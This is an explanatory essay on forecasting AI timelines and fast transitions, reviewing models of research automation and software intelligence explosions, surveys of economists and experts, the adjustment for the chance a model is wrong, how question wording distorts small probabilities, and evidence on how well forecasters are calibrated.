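Here $S$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ is the number of human researchers, $C$ is computing power and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and $E$ is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks. People work only on the tasks that remain, so automating half of all tasks is like doubling the staff, and automating 99% is like multiplying it by 100. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much extra labour and computing power help. A higher $\beta$ makes further software improvements harder to find, while a higher $v$ makes AI automate more tasks for each gain in effective compute.

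The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. The date is most sensitive to $\beta$ and $v$, so the earliest runs are mainly those in which improvements stay easy to find and each improvement automates many more tasks. Changing other inputs has modest effects. Although Kwa made several assumptions that delay automation, including that AI never automates every task, he concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

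A lot of the uncertainty is in that "unless". The simulation doesn't estimate the probability of a wall, so a forecaster has to get it from somewhere else. Kwa also draws each of his starting assumptions independently from a range with fixed ends. If two of them tend to be extreme together, or one lies outside its range, very early and very late dates are more likely than the runs suggest. He spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on its exact dates. He also doubts that anyone can test it against past data, since AI did little of the work in AI research before 2025.

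### Whether progress keeps accelerating

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models only what happens after AI can do all AI research. In a "software intelligence explosion", AI improves its own software faster and faster without additional computing power. Better software supplies more AI research labour, which produces better software.

Their model has three main inputs. One is how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research. Another is $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches a physical or mathematical limit.

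The importance of $r$ follows from the arithmetic of the loop. Suppose research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. At $r=1$ every doubling takes the same time. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. If the first doubling takes two months, ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take:

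| Value of $r$ | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 170 years |
| 0.8 | 4.1 years |
| 1.0 | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 1.0 years |
| 2.0 | 0.6 years |

These times leave out any growth in computing power and the limit on software, which slows progress as software approaches it. In the table, raising $r$ from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the wait from four years to one. The initial speed-up also matters, because halving the time of the first doubling halves every figure.

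Davidson and Houlden ran their model with many combinations of inputs. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into one. The second figure depends more on the limit to efficiency gains, since a low limit would end the explosion before it covered ten years of progress. They estimated this limit by interviewing people and asking others to review the results. In reply to a comment, one author agreed that the limit was much more uncertain than the simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

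The AI Futures model makes almost the same comparison between better research and harder problems, but it uses estimates of AI's research taste, while Davidson and Houlden look mainly at how quickly AI has come to need less computing power for the same performance. In August the AI Futures team found that it had left out the time a company needs to train an AI system with a new algorithm before it can use that algorithm. Including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspects there are other delays of this kind, so in a quarter of his runs he requires the step from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything to take at least six months.

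A small mistake of this sort can greatly change the chance of a transition within one year while barely affecting the chance within ten. Adding three months of delay to a run that takes eleven months moves it out of the one-year window. The same delay doesn't change whether a five-year run falls within one year or ten.

### From capable AI to economic growth

Neither model simulates the wider economy, but a survey by Karger and colleagues covers it. From October 2025 to February 2026, they asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public which of three scenarios would best describe AI by the end of 2030, and what would happen to American growth in each.

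In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of the jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not companies have adopted it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

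The survey then separates growth in general from growth in the rapid scenario. The ranges in the last column run from the group's median 10th-percentile forecast to its median 90th-percentile forecast.

| Group | Average chance of the rapid scenario | Growth in 2045–2049, overall | Growth in 2045–2049, given the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% a year | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
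| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% a year | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.8% a year | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

AI experts expected higher growth in the rapid scenario, with a median of 5.3% and a range of 2.3% to 9.3%. The researchers found that disagreement about growth came mainly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon it would arrive.

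These answers give a rough estimate of the tail. A typical economist gives a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the rapid scenario, and the scenario has a 14% chance. Multiplying the two gives a 1.4% chance of rapid AI followed by growth above 7% in the late 2040s. For the five years to 2030, the same calculation gives 1.4% for growth above 5.5%.

The survey asked about average growth over five years, so it doesn't show that economists think a single year of 15% growth is far less than 1% likely. One year at 15% and four at 2.5% average only 5%. The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the answers, to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating the spread. Some AI experts had forecast growth well above the cap. The pooled results therefore show what most respondents expect, but they leave out the part of the distribution above 10%, which matters most for a fast transition.

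### How broad the distribution should be

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence for a narrow range of dates. He is forecasting AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Smart, informed people who draw on different fields and evidence disagree about when it will arrive. If you hold a narrow range, he says, you must think it very unlikely that some of them see the matter more clearly than you do.

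He adds that many of these people have broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo, well known for expecting AI soon, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. His most likely year is 2028, and he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving in the next five years, which is equivalent to a constant hazard of 4.4% a year.

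The case against a narrow distribution is strong. A forecaster who is sure that AI will transform the world between 2040 and 2050 gives the next five years no probability, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that. But breadth alone doesn't determine how much probability the next five years should get. An 80% interval from 30 to 1,000 years also has a late end about 33 times its early end, yet a forecaster who held it would give the next five years only about 0.5%, assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic time scale. To reach Ord's 20%, a forecaster needs evidence about where to center the distribution, such as the trends in the two models or the opinions of people who have studied them.

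### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose someone builds a model of AI progress and gets a one in a million chance of a transition next year. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should adopt a number like this directly. The calculation gives the chance of the event if the argument behind it is sound. If $X$ is the event and $A$ now means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

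$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)P(\text{not }A).$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and a 1% chance of the event if it is. This possibility contributes 1% of 1%, or 100 in a million. The total probability is then about 101 in a million, roughly a hundred times the model's estimate of one in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so making the model's calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

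Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and his co-authors cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. In 1999, physicists put the chance that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had even a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

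The physicists' safety argument did contain a mistake. They had treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence that such collisions are safe, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for the mistake and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. So a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and the chance of disaster if the argument fails may be very small.

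The gap is clearest when the calculated probability is extremely low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster. No one could be confident enough in a chain of physical reasoning to justify a number that small.

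An obvious reply is that the two 1% figures are guesses. The reply is correct, and the guesses matter a great deal:

| Chance the model is wrong | Chance of the event if it is wrong | Total, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2 in a million |
| 1% | 0.1% | 11 in a million |
| 1% | 1% | 101 in a million |
| 10% | 1% | about 1,000 in a million |
| 10% | 10% | about 10,000 in a million |

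The range is too wide to treat one in ten thousand as a measurement. But rejecting the guesses behind it doesn't justify using one in a million directly, because that is also a guess. It assumes that the two unknown chances multiply to less than about one in a million, and a forecaster who defends it has to explain why. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when people have to choose and can't wait, rough and disputed probabilities are the only ones they have.

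A harder problem is that the method seems to give almost any event too high a probability. Someone could say there is a 1% chance that our understanding of pencils is wrong, and a 1% chance that dropping one would then destroy the world, which makes one in ten thousand overall. Ord and his co-authors answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the risks cancel. This settles whether to drop the pencil, but it doesn't explain why the probability is far below one in ten thousand. The better explanation is that if our understanding of pencils were wrong in some unknown way, we would still have no reason to expect that dropping one would destroy the world. Likewise, if the calculation of a lottery ticket's odds were wrong, the mistake would be no more likely to favour that ticket than any other.

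People have described in detail how a fast transition could happen, and a model that gives it a tiny chance may be wrong about a crucial point, such as whether $r$ is above 1. The chance of model error in this field is also well above 1%. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median forecast for full coding automation by about three to five years, and it attributes more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence.

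Uncertainty about a model should move a forecaster towards what they would believe without it. Suppose a model gives a 0.01% chance of transformative AI next year and has a 10% chance of being badly wrong. A forecaster who would otherwise use Davidson's central prior of 0.27%, treating AGI and transformative AI as the same here, ends up at 0.04%. One who would otherwise use the 4.4% implied by Ord's five-year estimate ends up at 0.45%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of more than ten, although they agree on the model and how far to trust it.

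The same correction lowers high estimates. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and he reduced it to 60% because the model seemed too confident. For forecasts near 10%, the correction often makes little difference. If a model gives 10% but has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and the true probability would be 5% in that case, the combined probability is 9.5%. If the model gives 0.1% instead, the same correction raises the probability to 0.59%, nearly six times as high.

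## How the question changes the answer

Changing how a survey asks for a low forecast can change the answer by much more than the factor of ten that can come from correcting a model for possible mistakes.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside the XPT, FRI asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks. As Rodriguez and Harris (2024) report in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. FRI then showed the same people eight or ten events with known low probabilities and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

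The drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million is a factor of 750,000. In the earlier example of a precaution against a billion-dollar loss, the most it would make sense to spend would fall from $50 million to $67.

The respondents had learned nothing new about the risks, so many of them probably had no definite number in mind either time. Someone who only wants to say "unlikely" may pick a number that looks low on the scale, and 5% looks low on a scale from 0 to 100. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan told an interviewer that she was an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI, and then put the chance at about 15%.

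FRI had changed two things between the surveys, the format of the answer and the list of examples, and either could explain the drop. In a follow-up, FRI cut the lowest probabilities from the list and found that several respondents were choosing the lowest number it offered. So the examples account for at least part of the effect. But respondents may also choose the lowest number to say that the risk is tiny, and Karger isn't sure how to interpret these answers.

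Readers of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about how much the answers depend on whether probabilities are expressed as odds or percentages. One expected odds to lower the answers even with few examples, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another expected the very rare examples to matter more. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving some people percentages with very rare examples, and others odds with common examples such as a coin toss.

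It is also unclear how much experts' answers would shift. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the XPT's experts already had considered views and because superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The XPT results provide some support for this. Superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so the percentage format evidently did not stop them from giving a very low number.

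A smaller effect could still be very large. One reader pointed out that experts' forecasts might shift by four orders of magnitude and superforecasters' by three, and both would still have shifted less than the public's. A shift of just one order of magnitude would turn a 1% forecast of a fast transition into 0.1%. As of September 2024, FRI had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters.

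The XPT's background material on AI risk also gave participants seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts' final median for extinction by 2100 was 3%. Its closeness to 5% is weak evidence that the list influenced them, because many of them already knew these estimates and the arguments behind them. The superforecasters saw the same list, and their final median was 0.38%.

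### Better ways to ask about rare events

According to older psychological research, people tend to treat a very small probability as zero until someone asks them about it, and then give it too much weight. Morris (2023) cites this research in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with FRI, to explain that rare events are hard to study because asking about them changes how people judge them. Some advocates of precaution therefore argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, policymakers should treat a 0.000001% chance of catastrophe as though it were a thousand times higher.

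A reader replied that most of the mistakes are probably overestimates. Few people think about one-in-a-hundred-million events, so someone who believes the chance is that small may say 0.001% because it already sounds like almost nothing. Underestimates seem less common, and a few of them would hardly affect a median. If this is right, the precautionary adjustment would raise numbers that are already too high. The guess is plausible and fits the public survey, but to test it FRI would need to ask about events with known probabilities.

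FRI planned two such tests. In one, skilled forecasters judge very unlikely events, and researchers check whether their answers contradict each other. In the other, the forecasters estimate the probabilities of events in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true values. FRI also suggested trying to ask only for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. The choice between two lottery tickets that defines a credence is the same kind of comparison. Forecasters don't have to produce a number with this method, but someone still has to choose which comparisons to offer, and the public survey shows how much that choice can matter.

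Other suggestions for FRI were to ask for the order of magnitude first and the exact number afterwards, or to show people what their answers imply. For example, a person who gives a 1% chance to extinction from any biological cause and 0.8% to extinction from a natural pandemic is implying that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk. They may want to change one of the answers when they see that.

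By September 2024, FRI was running a larger experiment, led by its collaborator Pavel Atanasov. Events such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators have roughly known frequencies, so researchers can ask about them in several ways and see which gives the most accurate answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some ways of asking were doing better than others, but that the team had forecasts from only a few hundred people and the result might not hold up. Even a firm result would leave some doubt about fast transitions, because forecasters judging an unprecedented event have no past frequency to recall, as they do for lightning deaths.

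### Asking for a year or for a probability

Surveys about a future technology can name a year and ask for the probability that the technology will exist by then (the fixed-year format), or name a probability and ask for the year (the fixed-probability format). The answers should agree. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2060 should also name 2060 when asked for the year by which it has a 50% chance.

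In its 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of two question formats. It asked some for the number of years until a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (roughly, AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people), and their median answer was 40 years. It asked others for the chance of this happening within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%.

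If the hazard is constant, a 50% chance over 40 years means 1.7% a year and 16% over ten years. A 30% chance over 40 years means 0.9% a year and 8.5% over ten years. At that rate, the chance would take 78 years to reach 50%. So the question's format alone moves the 50% date by 38 years and changes the ten-year chance by a factor of nearly two.

The hazard of 1.7% a year derived above from LEAP is based on a fixed-probability question, to which the experts answered 2039. If they respond to the format as the 2016 researchers did, asking them directly for the chance by 2039 would have produced a lower probability, and so a lower hazard, though the published answer is not enough to determine how much lower.

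The fixed-year format also has an advantage for short windows, because a forecaster who gives a fast transition a 0.1% chance in the next three years can state it directly. If the survey asks when the chance will reach 10%, the same forecaster can only name a distant year, and anyone who wants the three-year chance has to guess how the probability rises before then.

Asking the same person for the probabilities of stated values and for the values at stated probabilities shows whether their answers contradict each other. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people recruited online forecast quantities in a series of surveys, answering two sets of questions in both formats. Forecasters can check their own beliefs about a transition the same way by answering in one format and, a few weeks later, in the other.

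The description of the event can matter even more than the format. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they did not reach 50% until 2116. An occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify, although a respondent might reply that a job involves responsibility or human contact that no list of tasks includes. If the hazard is constant from 2023, the date for tasks implies a 25% chance within ten years, while the date for occupations implies 7%.

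### The length of the window

A longer window gives an event more time to happen, so its probability can't be lower and should usually be higher. Yet people often give nearly the same number for a short window and a long one. The best-known test of this comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team in the forecasting tournaments that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, a chapter by members of the team, describes a study of more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers.

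Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who helped lead the project, asked some forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was to fall within three months, and asked others the same question about six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

The ordinary forecasters' answers look reasonable individually, but together they imply that if Assad survived the first three months, which had a 60% chance, he had only about a 1.7% chance of falling in the next three. It is hard to believe that a large group of forecasters meant this, though it could make sense to someone who expected an immediate crisis that would either remove him or secure his position. The superforecasters' answers imply a 15% chance of his falling in the first three months and, if he survived, a 10.6% chance in the next three. Their 24% for the full six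 months is fairly close to the 28% that a constant hazard would give.

Insensitivity to the length of the time window is especially troublesome in forecasting fast transitions because the windows differ so much. Suppose people say 5% whether a survey asks about the next year or the next ten. An analyst who uses the one-year answer gets a hazard of 5% a year, which compounds to about 40% over a decade. The ten-year answer gives a hazard of only about 0.5% a year. The two estimates differ tenfold even though the respondents have the same vague belief.

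Showing several time windows side by side helps people notice when their answers are inconsistent, though it doesn't always work. One XPT participant recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is inconsistent if both questions start from the same date. Side-by-side windows may also prompt people to spread their answers out because they think they are supposed to. A better check is to ask for the probability that the event happens in the second period, given that it didn't happen in the first, and see whether the answer matches what the forecaster's earlier answers imply.

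### How many options there are

When people are unsure, they tend to spread probability evenly over whatever options a survey lists, which psychologists call partition dependence. Even a weak tendency to do this can cause people to greatly overestimate a small probability.

Imagine a forecaster who believes that a fast transition has a 1% chance, but whose answer is a mixture of 90% this belief and 10% an even split. With two options, "fast transition" and "no fast transition", the even split is 50% each and the forecaster says

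$$0.9\times1\%+0.1\times50\%=5.9\%.$$

A forecaster who believes the chance of a fast transition is 1% would answer 1.9% if it is one of ten options. If the survey lists four kinds of fast transition and a single option for none, an even split gives the four kinds 80% between them, and the forecaster's total for a fast transition rises to 8.9%. With two options, the same forecaster would answer 5.9%, and someone who believes 0.1% and leans equally toward an even split would answer 5.1%, even though their beliefs differ tenfold.

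Breaking an event into parts can also lower its apparent probability. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examines a finding that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each separate route to it. Suppose there are five routes to a fast transition, each with a 4% chance, and at most one of them can happen. The total is 20%, but a person who sees five small numbers may think the transition is very unlikely.

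Ingendahl and his co-authors reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. They suspected that these people had misunderstood what the route probabilities meant. A change in the average therefore doesn't show that a typical respondent has been swayed, and a survey should also report the spread of answers. For a fast transition, the safest approach is to ask for the total first, then the parts, and to point out any difference between the total and the sum of the parts.

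One complaint about a LEAP question on the state of AI at the end of 2030 concerned its options. The question offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, similar to those in the economists' survey. Even the slow scenario included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, and AI that can write a three-minute song as good as a major label's. There was no option for less progress. A critic argued that calling this scenario "slow" would raise people's expectations of AI by 2030.

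One of LEAP's researchers replied that the question asked for the best match, so a world with less progress would still count as slow. Some respondents also thought AI had already reached the slow scenario when they answered in 2025. Both points are fair, but neither rules out an influence from the labels or the number of options. To measure that influence, FRI would need to give some of the panel a fourth option below "slow" and compare their answers with those of the rest. The researcher said that LEAP tests how question wording and survey design affect its results, and that this question was never meant to cover extreme outcomes.

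### When a percentage is not a probability

The same LEAP question had a more serious problem. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The experts' average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* at first described these as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios, but an expected share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

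Suppose a forecaster thinks that 80% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 15% will choose it if progress is slower, because people read the scenarios differently. If $p$ is the forecaster's credence in rapid progress, the share they should expect is

$$0.80p+0.15(1-p)=0.15+0.65p.$$

| Credence in rapid progress | Expected share choosing "rapid" |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.1% |
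| 1% | 15.7% |
| 10% | 21.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |

The 0.1% and 1% forecasters give almost the same answer, and both answers are far above their credences. If we run the calculation backwards, an answer of 23% corresponds to a credence of about 12%. The same answer corresponds to 4% if the forecaster instead expects shares of 90% and 20%, and to 33% if the shares are 60% and 5%. We therefore can't infer from the published average how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, even if they all understood the question.

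The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. FRI scores this question by squared error, so forecasters do best to give the probability-weighted average of the possible shares, as in the table. If FRI scored by absolute error, the forecaster with a 10% credence would do best to answer 15%, because they give that share a 90% probability.

Few people probably did this calculation in the middle of a long survey. At least one of the panel's forecasters later said he had misread the question as asking for the chance that each scenario would get the most votes. Others may have given their own probability of rapid progress. The averages probably mix answers to all three questions in unknown proportions.

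After readers raised the problem in late 2025, FRI corrected the report and its public announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected text describes the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. FRI defended asking about the panel because it can check the panel's votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about which scenario came true. It also said that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which is supported by other evidence. The critics largely accepted this, but the corrected report still lacks the probabilities that the question didn't collect.

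Asking for the chance that most panelists will choose "rapid" would produce a real probability that FRI could score. LEAP's later question about AGI took this form. But for small credences, the possibility that the panel is wrong can dominate the answer. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 1% chance, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

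$$0.01\times0.90+0.99\times0.05\approx5.9\%.$$

Most of that 5.9% is the chance of a mistaken vote. The critics suggested asking people for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, how the panel would vote. In 2030 FRI could score the answers about the panel, and in the meantime the direct answers would give readers the experts' own probabilities.

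## How well forecasters' small probabilities have held up

The same people can answer 5% or one in 15 million depending on how a survey asks, so it helps to know which kind of answer tends to be closer to the truth. Psychologists have mostly found that people's small probabilities are too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) cites studies going back to the 1970s in which people overestimated the chance of rare events, underestimated the chance of very likely ones, and avoided answers close to 0% or 100%.

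Part of the reason is that probabilities can't go below zero. A forecaster who should say 0.1% can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points, but too high by up to 99.9. Suppose nine people on a panel of ten correctly say 0.1%, and the tenth misreads the question and says 5%. The panel's average is then 0.59%, nearly six times too high, whereas an answer of 0% from the tenth person would have lowered it only to 0.09%. The average is too high even if people are equally likely to be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, since answers of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% average 0.37%. The median is 0.1% in both examples, which is a good reason to prefer medians for questions about rare events.

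Missing information also keeps forecasts away from the ends of the scale. Someone who suspects that better-informed people could be surer than they are will move their answer toward 50%. This is sensible for one person, but the average of many such forecasts draws on more information than any of them had, and it is still just as cautious. Statisticians often correct for this by raising the odds to a power:

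$$o' = o^{\gamma}.$$

An exponent $\gamma$ above 1 pushes a forecast toward the nearer end of the scale, and one below 1 pulls it toward 50%. Han and Budescu describe an analysis of more than 2,000 forecasters in IARPA's geopolitical tournament, in which exponents above 1 improved the combined forecasts, although exponents below 1 did better in some cases. The choice matters much more for small probabilities than for middling ones:

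| Original forecast | After $\gamma = 1.5$ | After $\gamma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 42% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 16% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.003% | 0.56% |

Both exponents look like mild adjustments to a 40% forecast, but for a 1% forecast their results differ by a factor of about thirty. An exponent that works well on ordinary political questions could therefore badly distort a 1% forecast of a fast transition.

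### Confident forecasts in a tournament

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters, by contrast, were overconfident when they were very sure. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. They checked how often the outcome each person thought most likely actually happened. On average, people were 65.4% confident and were right 63.3% of the time, which is very good for questions this hard. But forecasts made with 95% confidence were right only 90% of the time. People claimed to be certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and 84% of those were right.

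Most of the questions had two possible answers, so giving 95% to one meant giving 5% to the other. If the same rates hold for those questions, outcomes forecasters gave 5% happened about 10% of the time, and those they considered impossible happened about 16% of the time.

The same people can overestimate rare events and still give forecasts of 1% that are too low. To see how, imagine 1,000 events that each have a 1% chance and 1,000 that each have a 10% chance. Forecasters can't always tell which kind they are looking at, and they mistake one for the other a fifth of the time:

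| | Events with a 1% chance | Events with a 10% chance | Number expected to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 1% | 800 | 200 | 28 of 1,000 |
| Forecast of 10% | 200 | 800 | 82 of 1,000 |

Random mistakes alone can make forecasters both overestimate rare events and be overconfident in their low forecasts. A psychologist who knew the true chances would report the overestimation, because the average forecast for the events with a 1% chance is 2.8%. A tournament organiser would report the overconfidence, because events that forecasters give a 1% chance happen 2.8% of the time.

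Like the organiser, someone who reads a 1% forecast of a fast transition knows the forecast but not the true chance. How far they should raise the forecast depends on what other events the forecaster might have mistaken for 1% events. If the example had only 100 events with a 10% chance instead of 1,000, the events called 1% would happen 1.2% of the time, and the forecasts would need almost no correction.

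IARPA tried to exclude questions from the tournament if their answers seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely, because it considered them too easy. A forecaster who said 2% was therefore usually disagreeing with the people who chose the question, and the tournament included few truly remote events. The same forecasters might have looked less overconfident if it had included more.

Moore and colleagues also found that the most confident forecasts did especially badly when people made them soon after a question opened. The average question was open for only 114 days, and a forecast about the next ten years is made much further ahead of its outcome. But an hour of training in probability roughly halved overconfidence during the following year, which suggests that much of the problem can be corrected.

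Statistical models have a better record near 10%. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) reproduces a chart from FiveThirtyEight, a website that forecast elections and sport. By June 2019 the site had made 107,962 forecasts of about 10%, and slightly fewer than 10% of those events had happened. Many of these forecasts must concern the same elections and sports seasons, so the number of independent tests is much smaller than 107,962.

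Good calibration is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* describes how forecasters can become calibrated by choosing each forecast so that it tends to offset the errors in their record so far. They don't need to understand the events, but they do need a long series of outcomes. Nobody can use this method to forecast a fast transition, because there are no earlier outcomes.

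None of these figures separates out forecasts of 1%, let alone 0.1%, and checking forecasts that low would take a very large number of questions. The closest evidence comes from a test of how much information low forecasts contain.

### How finely forecasters can distinguish probabilities

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether the difference between, say, 60% and 65% means anything in forecasts about world politics. They rounded 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions from the Good Judgment Project to make them vaguer. For example, they divided the probability scale into seven equal ranges, similar to the verbal categories that American intelligence analysts use, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range. If the exact numbers had been meaningless, rounding would not have made the forecasts less accurate.

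Rounding to seven ranges made the average Brier score of superforecasters 40% worse, and that of forecasters as a whole 2% worse. The lowest range ran from 0% to 14%, so rounding turned every forecast within it into about 7%. Its effects, which are the same for the range at the top of the scale, were mixed:

| Group | Average change in Brier score | Median change in Brier score | Median change in log-score error |
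|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 3.4% worse | 0.5% better | 7.5% better |
| Superforecasters | 85.8% worse | 32.2% worse | 55.0% worse |

For forecasters in general, distinguishing between probabilities from 0% to 14% did not improve scores on a typical question. The small gain from moving all of these forecasts to 7% could have come from forecasts that were too high, so it doesn't show that the 1% forecasts were too low. When an event doesn't happen, moving a 12% forecast down to 7% improves the score, while moving a 1% forecast up to 7% worsens it.

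Superforecasters lost a lot of accuracy when their low forecasts were replaced by 7%. This result in the table is consistent with what Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, that precise numbers were especially beneficial for very rare events. The percentages make the loss look larger than it was, though. If an event doesn't happen, a 2% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0004 and a 7% forecast has a score of 0.0049, which is about twelve times higher but still close to the perfect score of 0.

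In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, members of the same team estimate that superforecasters can reliably make at least 12 distinctions along the probability scale. They base this on how much accuracy the forecasts lose when rounded to the nearest 10%. But twelve evenly spaced categories would each be about eight percentage points wide, so 0.1%, 1% and 5% would all fall into the lowest one. The experiment shows that superforecasters' low forecasts are informative, but it doesn't show that superforecasters can tell 1% from 0.1%.

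The Brier score is poorly suited to checking small probabilities. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% can expect a score only 0.00008 worse than one who says 0.1%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the others, and gets an average score of about 0.125. Another can't tell which rare events will happen and knows only that each has a 5% chance, but is moderately good at predicting the others, and gets a better score of about 0.1.

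Tournaments that use the Brier score will therefore select people mainly for their skill with middling probabilities. Superforecasters may also be unusually good with very small ones, but being called a superforecaster is weak evidence of that. The forecasts that Friedman and colleagues studied also came, on average, only 76 days before the question closed.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Few people decades ago recorded probabilities that can be scored today. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses forecasts from 1988 and 1997, in which specialists and generalists judged the chances of certain political changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose subjects that change rarely and slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

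Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the shorter-range forecasts. So if expertise doesn't help over five years, it probably won't help over twenty-five.

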